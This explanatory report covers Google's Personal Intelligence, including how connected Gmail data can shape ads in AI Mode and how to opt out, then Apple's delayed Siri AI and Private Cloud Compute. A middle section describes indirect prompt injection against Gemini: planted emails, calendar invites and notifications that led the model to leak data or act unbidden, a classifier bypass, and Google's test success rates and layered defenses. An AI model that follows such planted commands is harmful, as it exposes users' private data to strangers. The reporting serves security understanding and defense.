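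Connecting Gmail only to the Gemini app probably does not currently let Google use a person's email to target ads, but Google has not promised to keep it that way. Google also plans to link the Gemini app to AI Mode, which does show personalized ads, and that link could give AI Mode access to emails quoted in Gemini chats. Google has not said whether it would keep these excerpts out of its advertising.

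The confusion could also lead people to turn off the wrong setting. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) quotes advice from the technology site Ars Technica that the easiest way to keep personal data out of ads is to disconnect the apps in Gemini's settings. Ars Technica also described a separate switch for Search. Someone who disconnected the apps only in Gemini would lose personal answers there, but Search could still use their email for ads.

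### From a hotel booking to an ad

Google's policy uses a hotel booking to show how Search might use an email. The steps below use invented details to extend that example to an ad.

1. The Harbor Inn in Portland, Maine, emails a confirmation for two adults and two children. While it just sits in Gmail, Google does not use it for ads.
2. The guest, who has connected Google Workspace to Search, asks AI Mode, "What can we do near our hotel?"
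3. AI Mode finds the booking and takes from it the hotel's location, the dates and the size of the party.
4. It suggests a lighthouse, a children's museum and a boat trip around the harbor.
5. Google's ad software looks for an ad that suits the question and the answer, and picks one from a company that runs boat trips in Portland.
6. Google saves the exchange in Search Services History. It may use that record to choose later ads, perhaps for children's raincoats.

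The guest typed neither "Portland" nor "children", so without the email, the ad software would have only the fact that someone was staying at a hotel somewhere. If one in 500 people who ask that question is going to Portland, a boat company that paid to reach all of them would waste nearly everything it spent, so the ad is worth showing only because of the booking. If people start typing shorter questions, as Momentic expects, more ads will depend on personal data.

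Before 2017, Google's software scanned messages for advertising whether or not the user had asked about them. Now an email seems to affect ads only after Search has used it, so a lawyer's email about a divorce should have no effect if Search never draws on it. This limit may be weaker for Discover, which picks articles without the user asking a question.

Google also doesn't give the email to the boat company. Advertisers can't see a user's inbox or photo library, and Google says it doesn't give them identifying details, such as a name or email address, without the user's permission. Still, if an ad appeared only to families about to visit Portland, the company could assume that anyone who clicked it was in one, and it would learn the guest's name when they booked. It is unclear whether advertisers can use connected data to target ads that narrowly.

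Google told Ars Technica that its ads would still depend on things like the question, the context of the answer and the user's interests, and would not be based directly on the inbox or photo library. As in Google's promise about AI training, the word "directly" leaves room for the use of summaries. The "summary" of a short email may be the whole email, so an ad based on it could in effect be based on the email itself.

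### What advertisers were told

Google announced tests of ads in AI Mode in May 2025. That November, 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode is still testing showing ads in search results* (2025) described sponsored results at the end of the page, which Google said were part of those tests.

By October 2026, Google was also testing ads for people who had connected their apps. On 17 October, Dobler (2026) told advertisers in *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos*, published on a German web-design site, that the ads used hints from Gmail, Calendar and Photos. On 27 October, Osmundson told Google Ads advertisers that insights from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive could shape the ads in AI Mode.

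A day later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* that Google was bringing the ads to ten more countries: Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were to follow by the end of the year. People in Malaysia and Singapore could already connect their apps to Search. People in the United Kingdom probably cannot, so they are likely to get ads based on their questions but not on their email.

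Google has published no figures on how many connected users see these ads or whether they click on them more often, so it is too early to tell how much the connected data is worth to advertisers.

### Health and other sensitive subjects

Google does not allow personalized ads based on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health. Health ads can still appear in AI Mode, because an ad for a clinic can match a question about joint pain without any personal data. Search Engine Land reported a small test of healthcare ads there in 2026. Google's ads liaison, Ginny Marvin, said the test was limited at first to ads without text disclaimers or "pinned" parts, which the advertiser fixes in place.

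The rule is harder to apply when personal data shapes the answer first. Suppose the user whose pharmacy receipt, appointment and searches together pointed to arthritis asked AI Mode for new kitchen tools. It might favor ones with easy-grip handles, and an ad for such tools would suit the answer. The user's health information would then have led to the ad, even though no advertiser had asked to reach people with arthritis. Google has not explained whether its rule would prevent this.

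MindLounge points out that a ban on targeting ads by sensitive category limits how a company uses inferences about people but does not stop its software from making them. It cites a 2013 study of about 58,000 Facebook volunteers, in which a simple algorithm distinguished gay men from straight men 88% of the time using only their "likes". An advertiser who cannot select people by sexual orientation may still reach much the same group through its tastes in music or television. This was possible long before Personal Intelligence, but an inbox gives the software much more information than a list of likes.

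### How to opt out

Shah and Sood give the same route through the settings, and a user should then also delete what Search has already saved:

1. In the Google Account, open "Data & privacy" and then "Personalization settings".
2. Choose "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services".
3. Under "Additional Personal Intelligence", open Connected Content Apps, which Google may now label "Connected Apps".
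4. Disconnect Google Workspace and Google Photos.
5. Open Search Services History and delete the saved activity.

The last step matters because disconnecting an app does not delete the saved activity. According to Shah, Google warns users when they disconnect that it can still use this data for ads. In the hotel example, Google could still use the exchange about Portland until the guest deleted it.

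Someone who follows these steps no longer gets answers based on their email and photos in AI Mode but can still get them in the Gemini app. Connected Content Apps has one button for each source, which controls both answers and ads, so users can't allow a source for answers while refusing it for ads.

The closest thing to that is My Ad Center, where users can turn off ad personalization across their account. TechSpot notes that this does not necessarily stop connected apps from supplying data to the AI features, which will suit people who want personal answers without targeted ads. However, Google has not said whether it counts an ad matched to a personal answer as a personalized ad. If Google treats the boat trip ad as only relevant to the page, the ad could still appear with personalization turned off.

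A user can go further and turn off Personalized Recommendations, though Shah warns that Search can still use their location, age and previous searches.

### The critics and Google's reply

Google's main defense is that connecting an app is optional. The critics mostly accept this but question what users have agreed to. Sood argues that someone may be happy for Google to use a booking to answer a question but not to choose ads. Shah doubts that most people would have agreed to the ad clause if Google had asked them.

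Their argument is strongest for people who connected Gmail to Search between January and mid-October, when the policy still ruled out ads based on Gmail content. The Verge reports, according to anoni.net, that these people may now see ads based on their email and photos. Their earlier choice to connect Gmail seems to count as consent under the new policy. Google could have avoided the problem by asking them again, or by applying the exception only to new connections.

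Ghedin complains that the wording is vague, "probably on purpose", and that Google urges people to try AI features so often that they can easily share something without noticing. He has no evidence about Google's motive. But the sentence is hard to apply without knowing which Google services show personalized ads, and even technology reporters interpret it differently.

In Google's favor, a person who searched for "things to do in Portland with children" would probably see an ad for the same boat trip, and few would object. But that person would have typed everything the ad was based on. With connected apps, users cannot tell from their own question which facts Google has used, and neither Google's statement nor its help text describes a label on the ad that would show them.

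The people who sent the emails have no say either. The hotel probably wouldn't mind, but a friend's message about an illness could also end up in an answer and influence the ads beside it. Some of the people who sued Google over Gmail scanning before 2017 raised much the same objection.

The law may give some users another way to refuse. In Taiwan, where people can connect their apps to Search, a business that uses personal data for marketing must offer a way to object the first time it does so, and must stop if the person objects. South Korea's regulator, by contrast, planned in January 2024 to let advertisers use data about online behavior without consent if the data did not identify anyone. Anoni.net compared these rules but did not determine how they would apply to an ad based on an AI summary of someone's email.

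The exception has little practical effect in the European Union because Google has not offered Personal Intelligence there. In October, MindLounge checked a paid Google AI account in Poland and found no option to link Gmail or Google Photos.

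## Could a stranger's email mislead the assistant or expose private data?

A stranger's email could do both. In Google's tests, a single planted email often got a Gemini model with no other protection to send out private information. Outside researchers have also disclosed three ways to use calendar invitations and phone notifications to make Gemini leak data or take unwanted actions. Google has fixed or reduced all three, and no attack on ordinary Personal Intelligence users appears to have been reported by early December 2026. But the underlying problem is that language models still do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read.

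### How an email becomes an instruction

Anyone who knows a person's address can send them an email, and a connected assistant may read it. Gemini's input then contains both the user's request and the stranger's words. The model is supposed to use the email as material for its answer, but it may carry out a command written in it. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the assistant.

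Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studies the problem. In their example, a user regularly asks Gemini to summarize unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends a message containing a command. Gemini retrieves it along with the rest and, if the command works, forwards the user's private emails to the attacker. They write the model's output as:

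y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))

The model reads the user's request, the user's private data and the attacker's text. The attacker controls only that text and can't see the private data in advance, so they have to write text that works on inboxes they have never read.

Personal Intelligence gives Gemini more chances to read such an email. Because the engine searches by meaning, a message that imitates a hotel confirmation could turn up when the user asks about a trip, even if the user never opened it.

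An email can also mislead Gemini without containing a command. If a fake airline notice gives a scammer's phone number, Gemini may repeat the number as a fact. A filter that looks for planted commands would find nothing to block, and Gemini's answer may leave out the odd sender address that would have made the user suspicious. The main protection is Gmail's ordinary filtering, which Google says blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

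### What an attacker needs

An attacker can steal data this way only if the model reads the attacker's text, has access to private data, and has a way to send that data out. An attacker who only wants to do damage, such as deleting appointments, doesn't need the model to have access to private data.

Connecting several apps increases the potential harm because one planted message may expose data from all of them. A stranger can't normally put text in someone's photo library, but could use an email to try to make Gemini search it. The table shows what each product combines.

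| | Text a stranger can supply | Private data within reach | Ways to act or send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Emails, invitations, shared files, web pages | Up to six connected sources and past chats | Changes to Calendar and Keep; calls and messages on Android; emails through Gemini Tasks, after asking |
| AI Mode | Emails, invitations, web pages | Gmail, Calendar and Photos, with Wallet being added | New calendar events; tasks passed to outside services such as Canva |
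| Gemini in Chrome | Web pages, and emails if Gmail is connected | Connected apps and logged-in websites | For some US subscribers, tasks on websites using saved passwords |

All three products have some of each ingredient. Chrome's combination looks the riskiest, since anyone can publish a web page and the browser may already be logged in to the user's accounts. AI Mode can do less; for example, it cannot move money. Whether its calendar events could leak anything depends on what it can write in them and who can see them.

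### Weaknesses that researchers disclosed

In August 2025, the security company SafeBreach demonstrated an attack on Gemini through calendar invitations, according to *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (Gülen, 2026). Text planted in an invitation took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their day. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reported that the attack could expose emails and let the attacker control smart-home devices. Google says it has fixed the bug.

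That same month, SafeBreach told Google about another weakness, which it made public in June 2026. The attack got Gemini to treat the user's "yes" to a harmless question as consent to something else. It used notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*. An attacker could have operated devices in the victim's home or secretly changed phone numbers in their contacts, which would help with later scams. Google reduced the risk in mid-November 2025 by improving its filters, according to *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

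A week after Personal Intelligence launched, another security company, Miggo, disclosed a new weakness in how Gemini handled invitations. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini replied normally but also created a calendar event summarizing their private meetings, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Google had confirmed and fixed the weakness by the time the findings appeared.

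Miggo's attack probably put companies at more risk than home users. The attacker could read the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). Personal calendars are normally private. Work accounts could not use Personal Intelligence.

The attack is still worrying because it got past defenses Google had built to stop such attacks. A separate model checked for malicious text but missed Miggo's because the wording seemed harmless, according to *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026). A request to summarize someone's meetings is suspicious only if it comes from the wrong person. Android Authority also reported that the method worked despite the changes Google had made after SafeBreach's calendar attack.

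Documents and business data have been at risk too. SecurityWeek reported that Google had patched a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, its product for companies, that exposed corporate data. In August 2026, *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) described a newer method that stole data from xAI's Grok. The method only made Gemini produce content it normally refuses, and Google had not fully fixed that flaw.

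### How Google defends Gemini

Google uses several defenses, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes those in the Gemini app and Workspace.

Some of Google's defenses act before or while Gemini reads an email. Google trains its models on example attacks so they learn to ignore planted commands. Separate models called classifiers check emails and files for malicious instructions, and the software can drop the suspicious item or block the whole answer. Google also surrounds the remaining text with reminders to do what the user asked and ignore anything else.

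Other defenses limit the damage if Gemini follows a command anyway. The software removes suspicious links from answers and does not load images from outside addresses, because loading one could send private data to an attacker's server. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. When Google stops an attack, it may show the user a notice explaining what happened.

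Asking people to confirm an action protects them only if the request comes at the right moment and they understand it. SafeBreach's notification attack exploited the user's answer. In Miggo's demonstration, Gemini created the event without the user noticing, perhaps because adding an appointment seems less dangerous than deleting one.

Google also sets fixed rules for which tools Gemini may use and in what order, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Google can change these rules quickly without retraining a model. For example, a rule could stop Gemini from sending any email after it has read one from a stranger. Clever wording in the stranger's email would not get around this rule, but the rule would also stop Gemini from answering genuine messages from new contacts, such as a plumber.

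### What Google's tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested how often planted text could make a Gemini model give away private information. In each test, the user asked for a summary of their latest email or of a calendar invitation. The model's input also contained an invented secret, such as a passport number. An attack counted as successful only if the model sent the secret to the attacker's email address or wrote it into the shared calendar event. The researchers used three automated methods to find effective wording for the planted text, then tested that wording on examples that had not been used to find it.

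Google first tested a version of Gemini 2.0 without defenses against these attacks. In every setting, at least one attack method succeeded in more than 70% of 500 test cases, and finding highly effective wording cost less than $10. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist them. The table shows how often each method obtained a passport number.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
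|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After training, the attacks' average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. But a real attacker would use the best method available, which still worked more than half the time with email and nearly always with the calendar. Google had included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, so the model's resistance carried over only partly to an action it had not been trained on.

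The researchers had much more success when they added a warning, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut the best attack method's success rate on Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. With both the warning and the extra training, attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.2% of the time. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want Gemini to share private details, such as a passport number with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also caution that it may work less well against attacks that involve several actions.

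The researchers write that testing Gemini 2.5 only with old attacks would have made it seem much safer than it was. A set of 1,799 prompts that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, but attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 worked far more often.

The tests left out the product's other safeguards, and the Gemini app now uses Gemini 4 models, so these are not success rates for Personal Intelligence. But newer models are not necessarily safer. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, since a planted command is also an instruction.

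Google has published less about how well the finished product resists prompt injections. Venkatachary writes only that Google has "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections". Gavish explains that Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with a defense switched on and then off, but he gives no results. The only percentage he gives, a 75% boost, is for generating test data, not for stopping attacks.

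An attacker can benefit even from a low success rate. If 10,000 people's assistants read a planted email and 6.2% followed its instructions, the attacker would get data from 620 people. The programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the 1% that work. That is too harsh if several independent defenses back up the filter. Three that each stopped 90% of attacks would together let through one in a thousand. But the defenses may not be independent, since Gemini may miss the same malicious wording that a filter misses.

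### What encryption does not stop

Google's encryption in storage and transit doesn't stop an email with planted commands, which arrives through Gmail like any other message. Gemini reads the inbox decrypted, so any command it follows can act on readable text.

This kind of encryption also doesn't stop someone who has the user's password or unlocked phone, because Google decrypts the data for anyone who appears to be the account holder. Connecting more apps makes this access more useful to a thief, who can ask Gemini to summarize years of mail instead of reading it.

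### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to try prompt injection, though the clearest evidence comes from web pages, not email. In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the planted text it found was meant to play a prank, promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data, but these looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

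By July, the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way.

The lack of reported attacks on Personal Intelligence users is only modestly reassuring. Google's search did not cover private inboxes. Victims also might not notice an attack, because Gemini can leak data while giving a normal answer, as it did in Miggo's demonstration.

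Gavish writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Arntz advises people to disconnect anything an assistant doesn't need, particularly email and cloud storage. In the Gemini app, doing so means disconnecting all of Workspace, including the calendar.

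## Why was Apple's personalized Siri late, and what finally shipped?

In June 2024 Apple promised a Siri that could use information in a person's mail, messages and photos. It delivered it in September 2026, after abandoning a first version that its software chief called too unreliable to release. The version that shipped, Siri AI, runs on models that Apple built with its rival Google.

### The promise and the advertising

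On 10 June 2024, Apple announced a group of AI features called Apple Intelligence. Apple (2024) called it "the personal intelligence system for iPhone, iPad, and Mac", nineteen months before Google launched a product named Personal Intelligence.

Apple released some of the features over the following months, including writing tools and notification summaries. The new Siri was supposed to come later and use "personal context", meaning the information on a person's devices. It would also take account of what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, gave Ulanoff (2025) an example in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. A user could ask for the podcast a colleague had sent, and Siri would find it whether it was in a text message or an email.

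Apple showcased personalized Siri, a high-priority feature, in celebrity advertisements for its top iPhones before releasing it, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features*. In one advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri answers immediately.

### The delay

On 7 March 2025, Apple admitted that the new Siri would be late. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) quotes a spokeswoman's statement that "It's going to take us longer than we thought". Apple now expected to release the features "in the coming year". Pixel Envy criticized Apple for giving the statement to a few reporters and not publishing it on its website.

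A week later, Bloomberg reported on an internal meeting held by Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri. Walker told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to the passage quoted in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025).

An assistant that fails on a fifth to a third of requests would soon lose its users' trust. But the figures come from a leak, and it is unclear which requests Apple tested.

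Walker added that Apple's competitors might have released features in that state.

### Lawsuits and new managers

Some people sued Apple after buying iPhones for the promised Siri. By June 2025, the company faced several class actions in the United States and Canada, according to MacTrast's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Tells Us Why Personalized Siri Isn’t Ready* (2025).

In May 2026, Apple asked a US court to approve a $250 million settlement. TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026) reported that it covers about 36 million iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max and iPhone 16 range phones sold between June 2024 and March 2025. That averages about $7 a phone before legal fees, though people who file a claim will get more if many others don't. All of these models can run Siri AI, so owners who kept their phones eventually got what Apple had advertised.

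In 2025 Apple also put Mike Rockwell, who had led development of its Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri. Its AI chief, John Giannandrea, was to retire in 2026, according to a headline carried by IBTimes UK's *Apple Taps Google Gemini to Power Siri AI*. Amar Subramanya, who had led engineering for Google's Gemini assistant, became Apple's vice president of AI.

John Ternus replaced Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive on 1 September 2026. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026) had noted the change in June. Cook had held the job for 15 years, so his departure may have had little to do with Siri.

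### How Apple explained the delay

Federighi gave the fullest account in June 2025. He said Apple had worked on two designs, which he called V1 and V2. V1 was working by the June 2024 announcement, and the videos Apple showed that day were of V1. Apple was confident that it could release V1 by December 2024 or, failing that, in spring 2025.

Engineers then spent months improving V1's search and getting it to work with more apps. It still fell short of the quality Apple wanted, and in the spring of 2025 the company decided to move to V2. "This just doesn't work reliably enough to be an Apple product," Federighi told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *Craig Federighi confirms Apple’s first attempt at an AI Siri wasn’t good* (Peters, 2025).

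He did not explain exactly what went wrong, but he described V1 as about half of V2, which he said would extend a single design across all of Siri. This suggests that V1 handled only some requests and left the rest to the old Siri software. A request such as "When I get home, remind me to play the podcast Joz sent" would then need both systems, one to find the podcast and the other to set the reminder, and it could fail when one passed it to the other.

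Rockwell gave a different account in June 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him as saying that "last year" Apple had a first version working, an incremental addition that gave the original Siri tool calling. But the team felt it did not deliver the experience they wanted, so they "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt Siri on new models.

Federighi and Rockwell both said that Apple first added AI to the old Siri and later replaced that design, but they differed on how much it replaced. Federighi told Ulanoff that V2 was not a fresh start, while Rockwell said it was. They may have differed because Apple changed its plans again after Federighi spoke. Its agreement with Google, which gave Siri new models, came seven months later.

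They also gave different reasons, with Rockwell presenting the rebuild as a choice to aim higher and Federighi admitting that the first version was unreliable. The figures attributed to Walker support Federighi's account. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) questioned whether Rockwell's explanation was satisfying, because a company with Apple's experience arguably should have known from the start what a real AI assistant would require.

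Apple's aims changed as well. In June 2025, Federighi said that a chatbot "was never the goal". *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025) quoted Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, as saying that Apple Intelligence was not a destination for users. A year later, Apple announced a separate Siri app for long conversations.

### The agreement with Google

Apple and Google announced their agreement on 12 January 2026, two days before Google launched Personal Intelligence. In a joint statement of two paragraphs, published by Google (2026), they said that:

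- the collaboration would last several years;
- the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology";
- those models would help run a more personalized Siri in 2026;
- Apple had chosen Google's technology, after an evaluation, as "the most capable foundation" for its own models;
- Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests.

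The companies said nothing about money, and Apple declined to discuss the terms, according to Daring Fireball (2026). The widely repeated price of about $1 billion a year comes from press reports. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* said only that Apple "could" pay that much. The Keyword attributed the same price, and a size of 1.2 trillion parameters for the main server model, to TechCrunch, Bloomberg and Tom's Guide, but Apple has confirmed neither figure. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are generally more capable.)

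If the price is accurate, Google still pays Apple far more than it receives from Apple. Court documents from the US antitrust case over Google's search business showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine.

Google therefore earns money from an iPhone owner who chooses Siri over the Gemini app, though it gives up the chance to learn from that person's questions. Apple got a capable assistant sooner than it probably could have built one alone, but it now depends on a competitor for the technology behind a feature it uses to sell phones.

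Apple has played down how much it took from Google. Federighi told reporters in June that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). He also said Apple uses none of the Gemini app's code, according to the longer transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Siri gets facts about the world from a service that Apple has built over many years, not from Google Search.

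Subramanya said that four of Apple's five new models were trained on proprietary data and then refined with the outputs of Google's best Gemini models. This is usually called distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers and gains some of its ability, but is much cheaper to run. Subramanya said only that the fifth and most capable model was similar in quality to Google's best. It may be a modified Gemini, as the press reports claimed, but Apple describes all five as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

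### What Apple announced in June and released in September

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 at its annual developers' conference. Fortune (2026) wrote that it delivered the improvements Apple had promised in 2024, and it included all three parts of that promise.

| Promised in 2024 | Apple's example in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using personal context | Finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email |
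| Taking account of what is on the screen | Suggesting what to bring when a text about a potluck is open |
| Acting inside apps | Adding the chosen recipe to Notes, or editing and sharing a set of photos |

Apple (2026) also added features that were not in the original plan. Siri can answer questions using current information from the web, for example about a musician's next concert. In Mail and Messages, it can draft text in the style the user normally uses with each person, such as short bullet points for a manager. The Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices.

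Most of Apple's personal examples are lookups, while Google's main examples rely much more on inference. Apple's choice is more modest, but users can check its results more easily.

Siri AI came out on 14 September as an English-only beta with iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's software. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 onward, an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later (plus a few other models), or a Vision Pro. It also works on recent Apple Watches when a supported iPhone is nearby. Many people who installed iOS 27 did not get Siri AI, because iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11.

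Siri AI doesn't require a subscription, but Apple limits how much people can use some features that rely on its servers. Most paid iCloud+ storage plans raise those limits. PhoneArena noted that Apple had never before tied a Siri feature to a subscription.

Federico Viticci, who reviews Apple's software for the site MacStories, spent a month with the test version. In *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci (2026) found it "dramatically better" at ordinary Siri tasks. It understood requests with more nuance and could set several timers from one command. But he did not consider it an agent that could carry out long tasks, and he missed having support for other companies' apps. Those apps work with Siri's personal context only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the search system built into Apple's devices.

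On 26 October, Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. iOS 27.2, released the same day, lets Siri recall earlier conversations, so a user can ask about a restaurant it once recommended, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). Apple has since begun testing iOS 27.3.

iPhone and iPad users in the European Union still couldn't use Siri AI after the October update, AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported. In a note on Apple's *macOS 27* page, the company blames the Digital Markets Act. Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac or Vision Pro, which fits that explanation, because the EU has applied the law's gatekeeper rules to the software of the iPhone and iPad but not to that of the Mac. Siri AI is also unavailable in China, where Apple says it is working through regulatory requirements.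 Apple does not list Switzerland or the United Kingdom as exclusions, although Google's feature is missing from both.

### What happens on the phone

Apple's software uses the same basic method as Google's, but it keeps the searchable index on the device.

Suppose a user says, "Send Sam the confirmation number for our hotel." From Federighi's description, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A model on the phone converts the speech to text.
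2. A program called the System Orchestrator searches the Spotlight index, which can match items by meaning, and finds the hotel's email.
3. The orchestrator determines whether a model on the phone can handle the request. If the task is too hard, it contacts a larger model on Private Cloud Compute.
4. It uses the App Toolbox, which gives Siri access to actions inside apps, to put the number in a message to Sam.

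The index and the toolbox work entirely on the device, but personal data can still leave it. If a server has to compare three hotel bookings, for example, it needs the details of those bookings. Apple allows for this in its release, where it promises that Private Cloud Compute will not store the personal data it handles.

Apple lists five models in its technical description of the system.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
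|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General tasks; 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | Expressive voices and more accurate dictation; 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

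AFM 3 Core Advanced is too large for a phone to run in the normal way. A model's parameters usually have to sit in working memory, which the phone also needs for everything else. If each parameter took up half a byte, its 20 billion parameters would fill 10 gigabytes of memory, and many of the devices that run the model have only 12. Apple therefore keeps the whole model in the slower storage that holds photos and apps. For each request, the software loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters it needs, which would take up at most 2 gigabytes on the same assumption.

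Apple had people compare its new models with those from 2025. The raters preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7% of prompts and the older server model's on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For AFM 3 Core, the split was 45.6% to 23.3%. These are big improvements, but the tests covered general writing and questions, so they did not measure how often Siri finds the right email.

### Private Cloud Compute

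The company that runs an ordinary cloud service can usually read the requests a phone sends to it and keep copies. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to prevent this. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* names the five requirements the company set for the system.

| Requirement | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request, then keeps none of it |
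| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the protections, so they do not depend on staff following a policy |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's own engineers have no special way in, even to fix a fault |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published |

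The last requirement supports the others. A device sends a request only if the server first proves cryptographically that it is running software Apple has approved. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. Users still have to trust Apple to decide what to approve, but it would be hard for the company to start copying requests without leaving evidence in the published code.

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple chips in Apple data centers. Apple then extended it to Google Cloud for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, so Siri's hardest requests can now go to a Google data center. Few readers of the January statement would have expected this. The statement remains accurate only because Apple now counts those servers as part of Private Cloud Compute.

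Google owns the machines, so Apple needs protection against Google as well as outsiders. The servers use confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory while a program uses it, so that whoever runs the machine cannot read it. Researchers have broken such protections before, and Apple says it does not rely on them alone. It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered one unnoticed. For the most sensitive components, hardware from at least two independent suppliers has to confirm which software is running, so a flaw in one supplier's chip would not be enough to make an iPhone accept a server running the wrong software.

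Apple wrote in June that the Google Cloud servers would reach the full set of these protections gradually during the summer preview, so some early testers may have used Siri AI without all of them.

Apple also paid an outside firm, Ernst & Young, to examine its controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute servers, as described in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The examination covered the year to 30 April 2026, which ended more than five weeks before Apple announced the move into Google's data centers.

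## How do Gemini and Siri differ in what they know and who can see it?

Gemini can use years of mail, searches and viewing history that Google stores on its servers. Siri AI works mainly from the messages, emails, photos and app content on a person's own devices. Google can keep, review and train on parts of what Gemini uses. Apple designed Siri AI so that neither Apple nor Google can read the requests sent to its servers.

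The table compares Gemini and Siri as of early December 2026. Apple's entries for training, human review and advertising are based on policies it published in 2025, before it announced Siri AI.

| | Personal Intelligence | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Gmail and other Workspace apps, Photos, YouTube, Search services, Contacts, Wallet (fewer in AI Mode) | Messages, emails, photos, calendar entries, the screen, and other companies' apps that support it |
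| Where the data is processed | Google's servers | The device, with harder requests going to Private Cloud Compute |
| Default setting | Off until the user connects an app | Part of the system software; users can turn it off |
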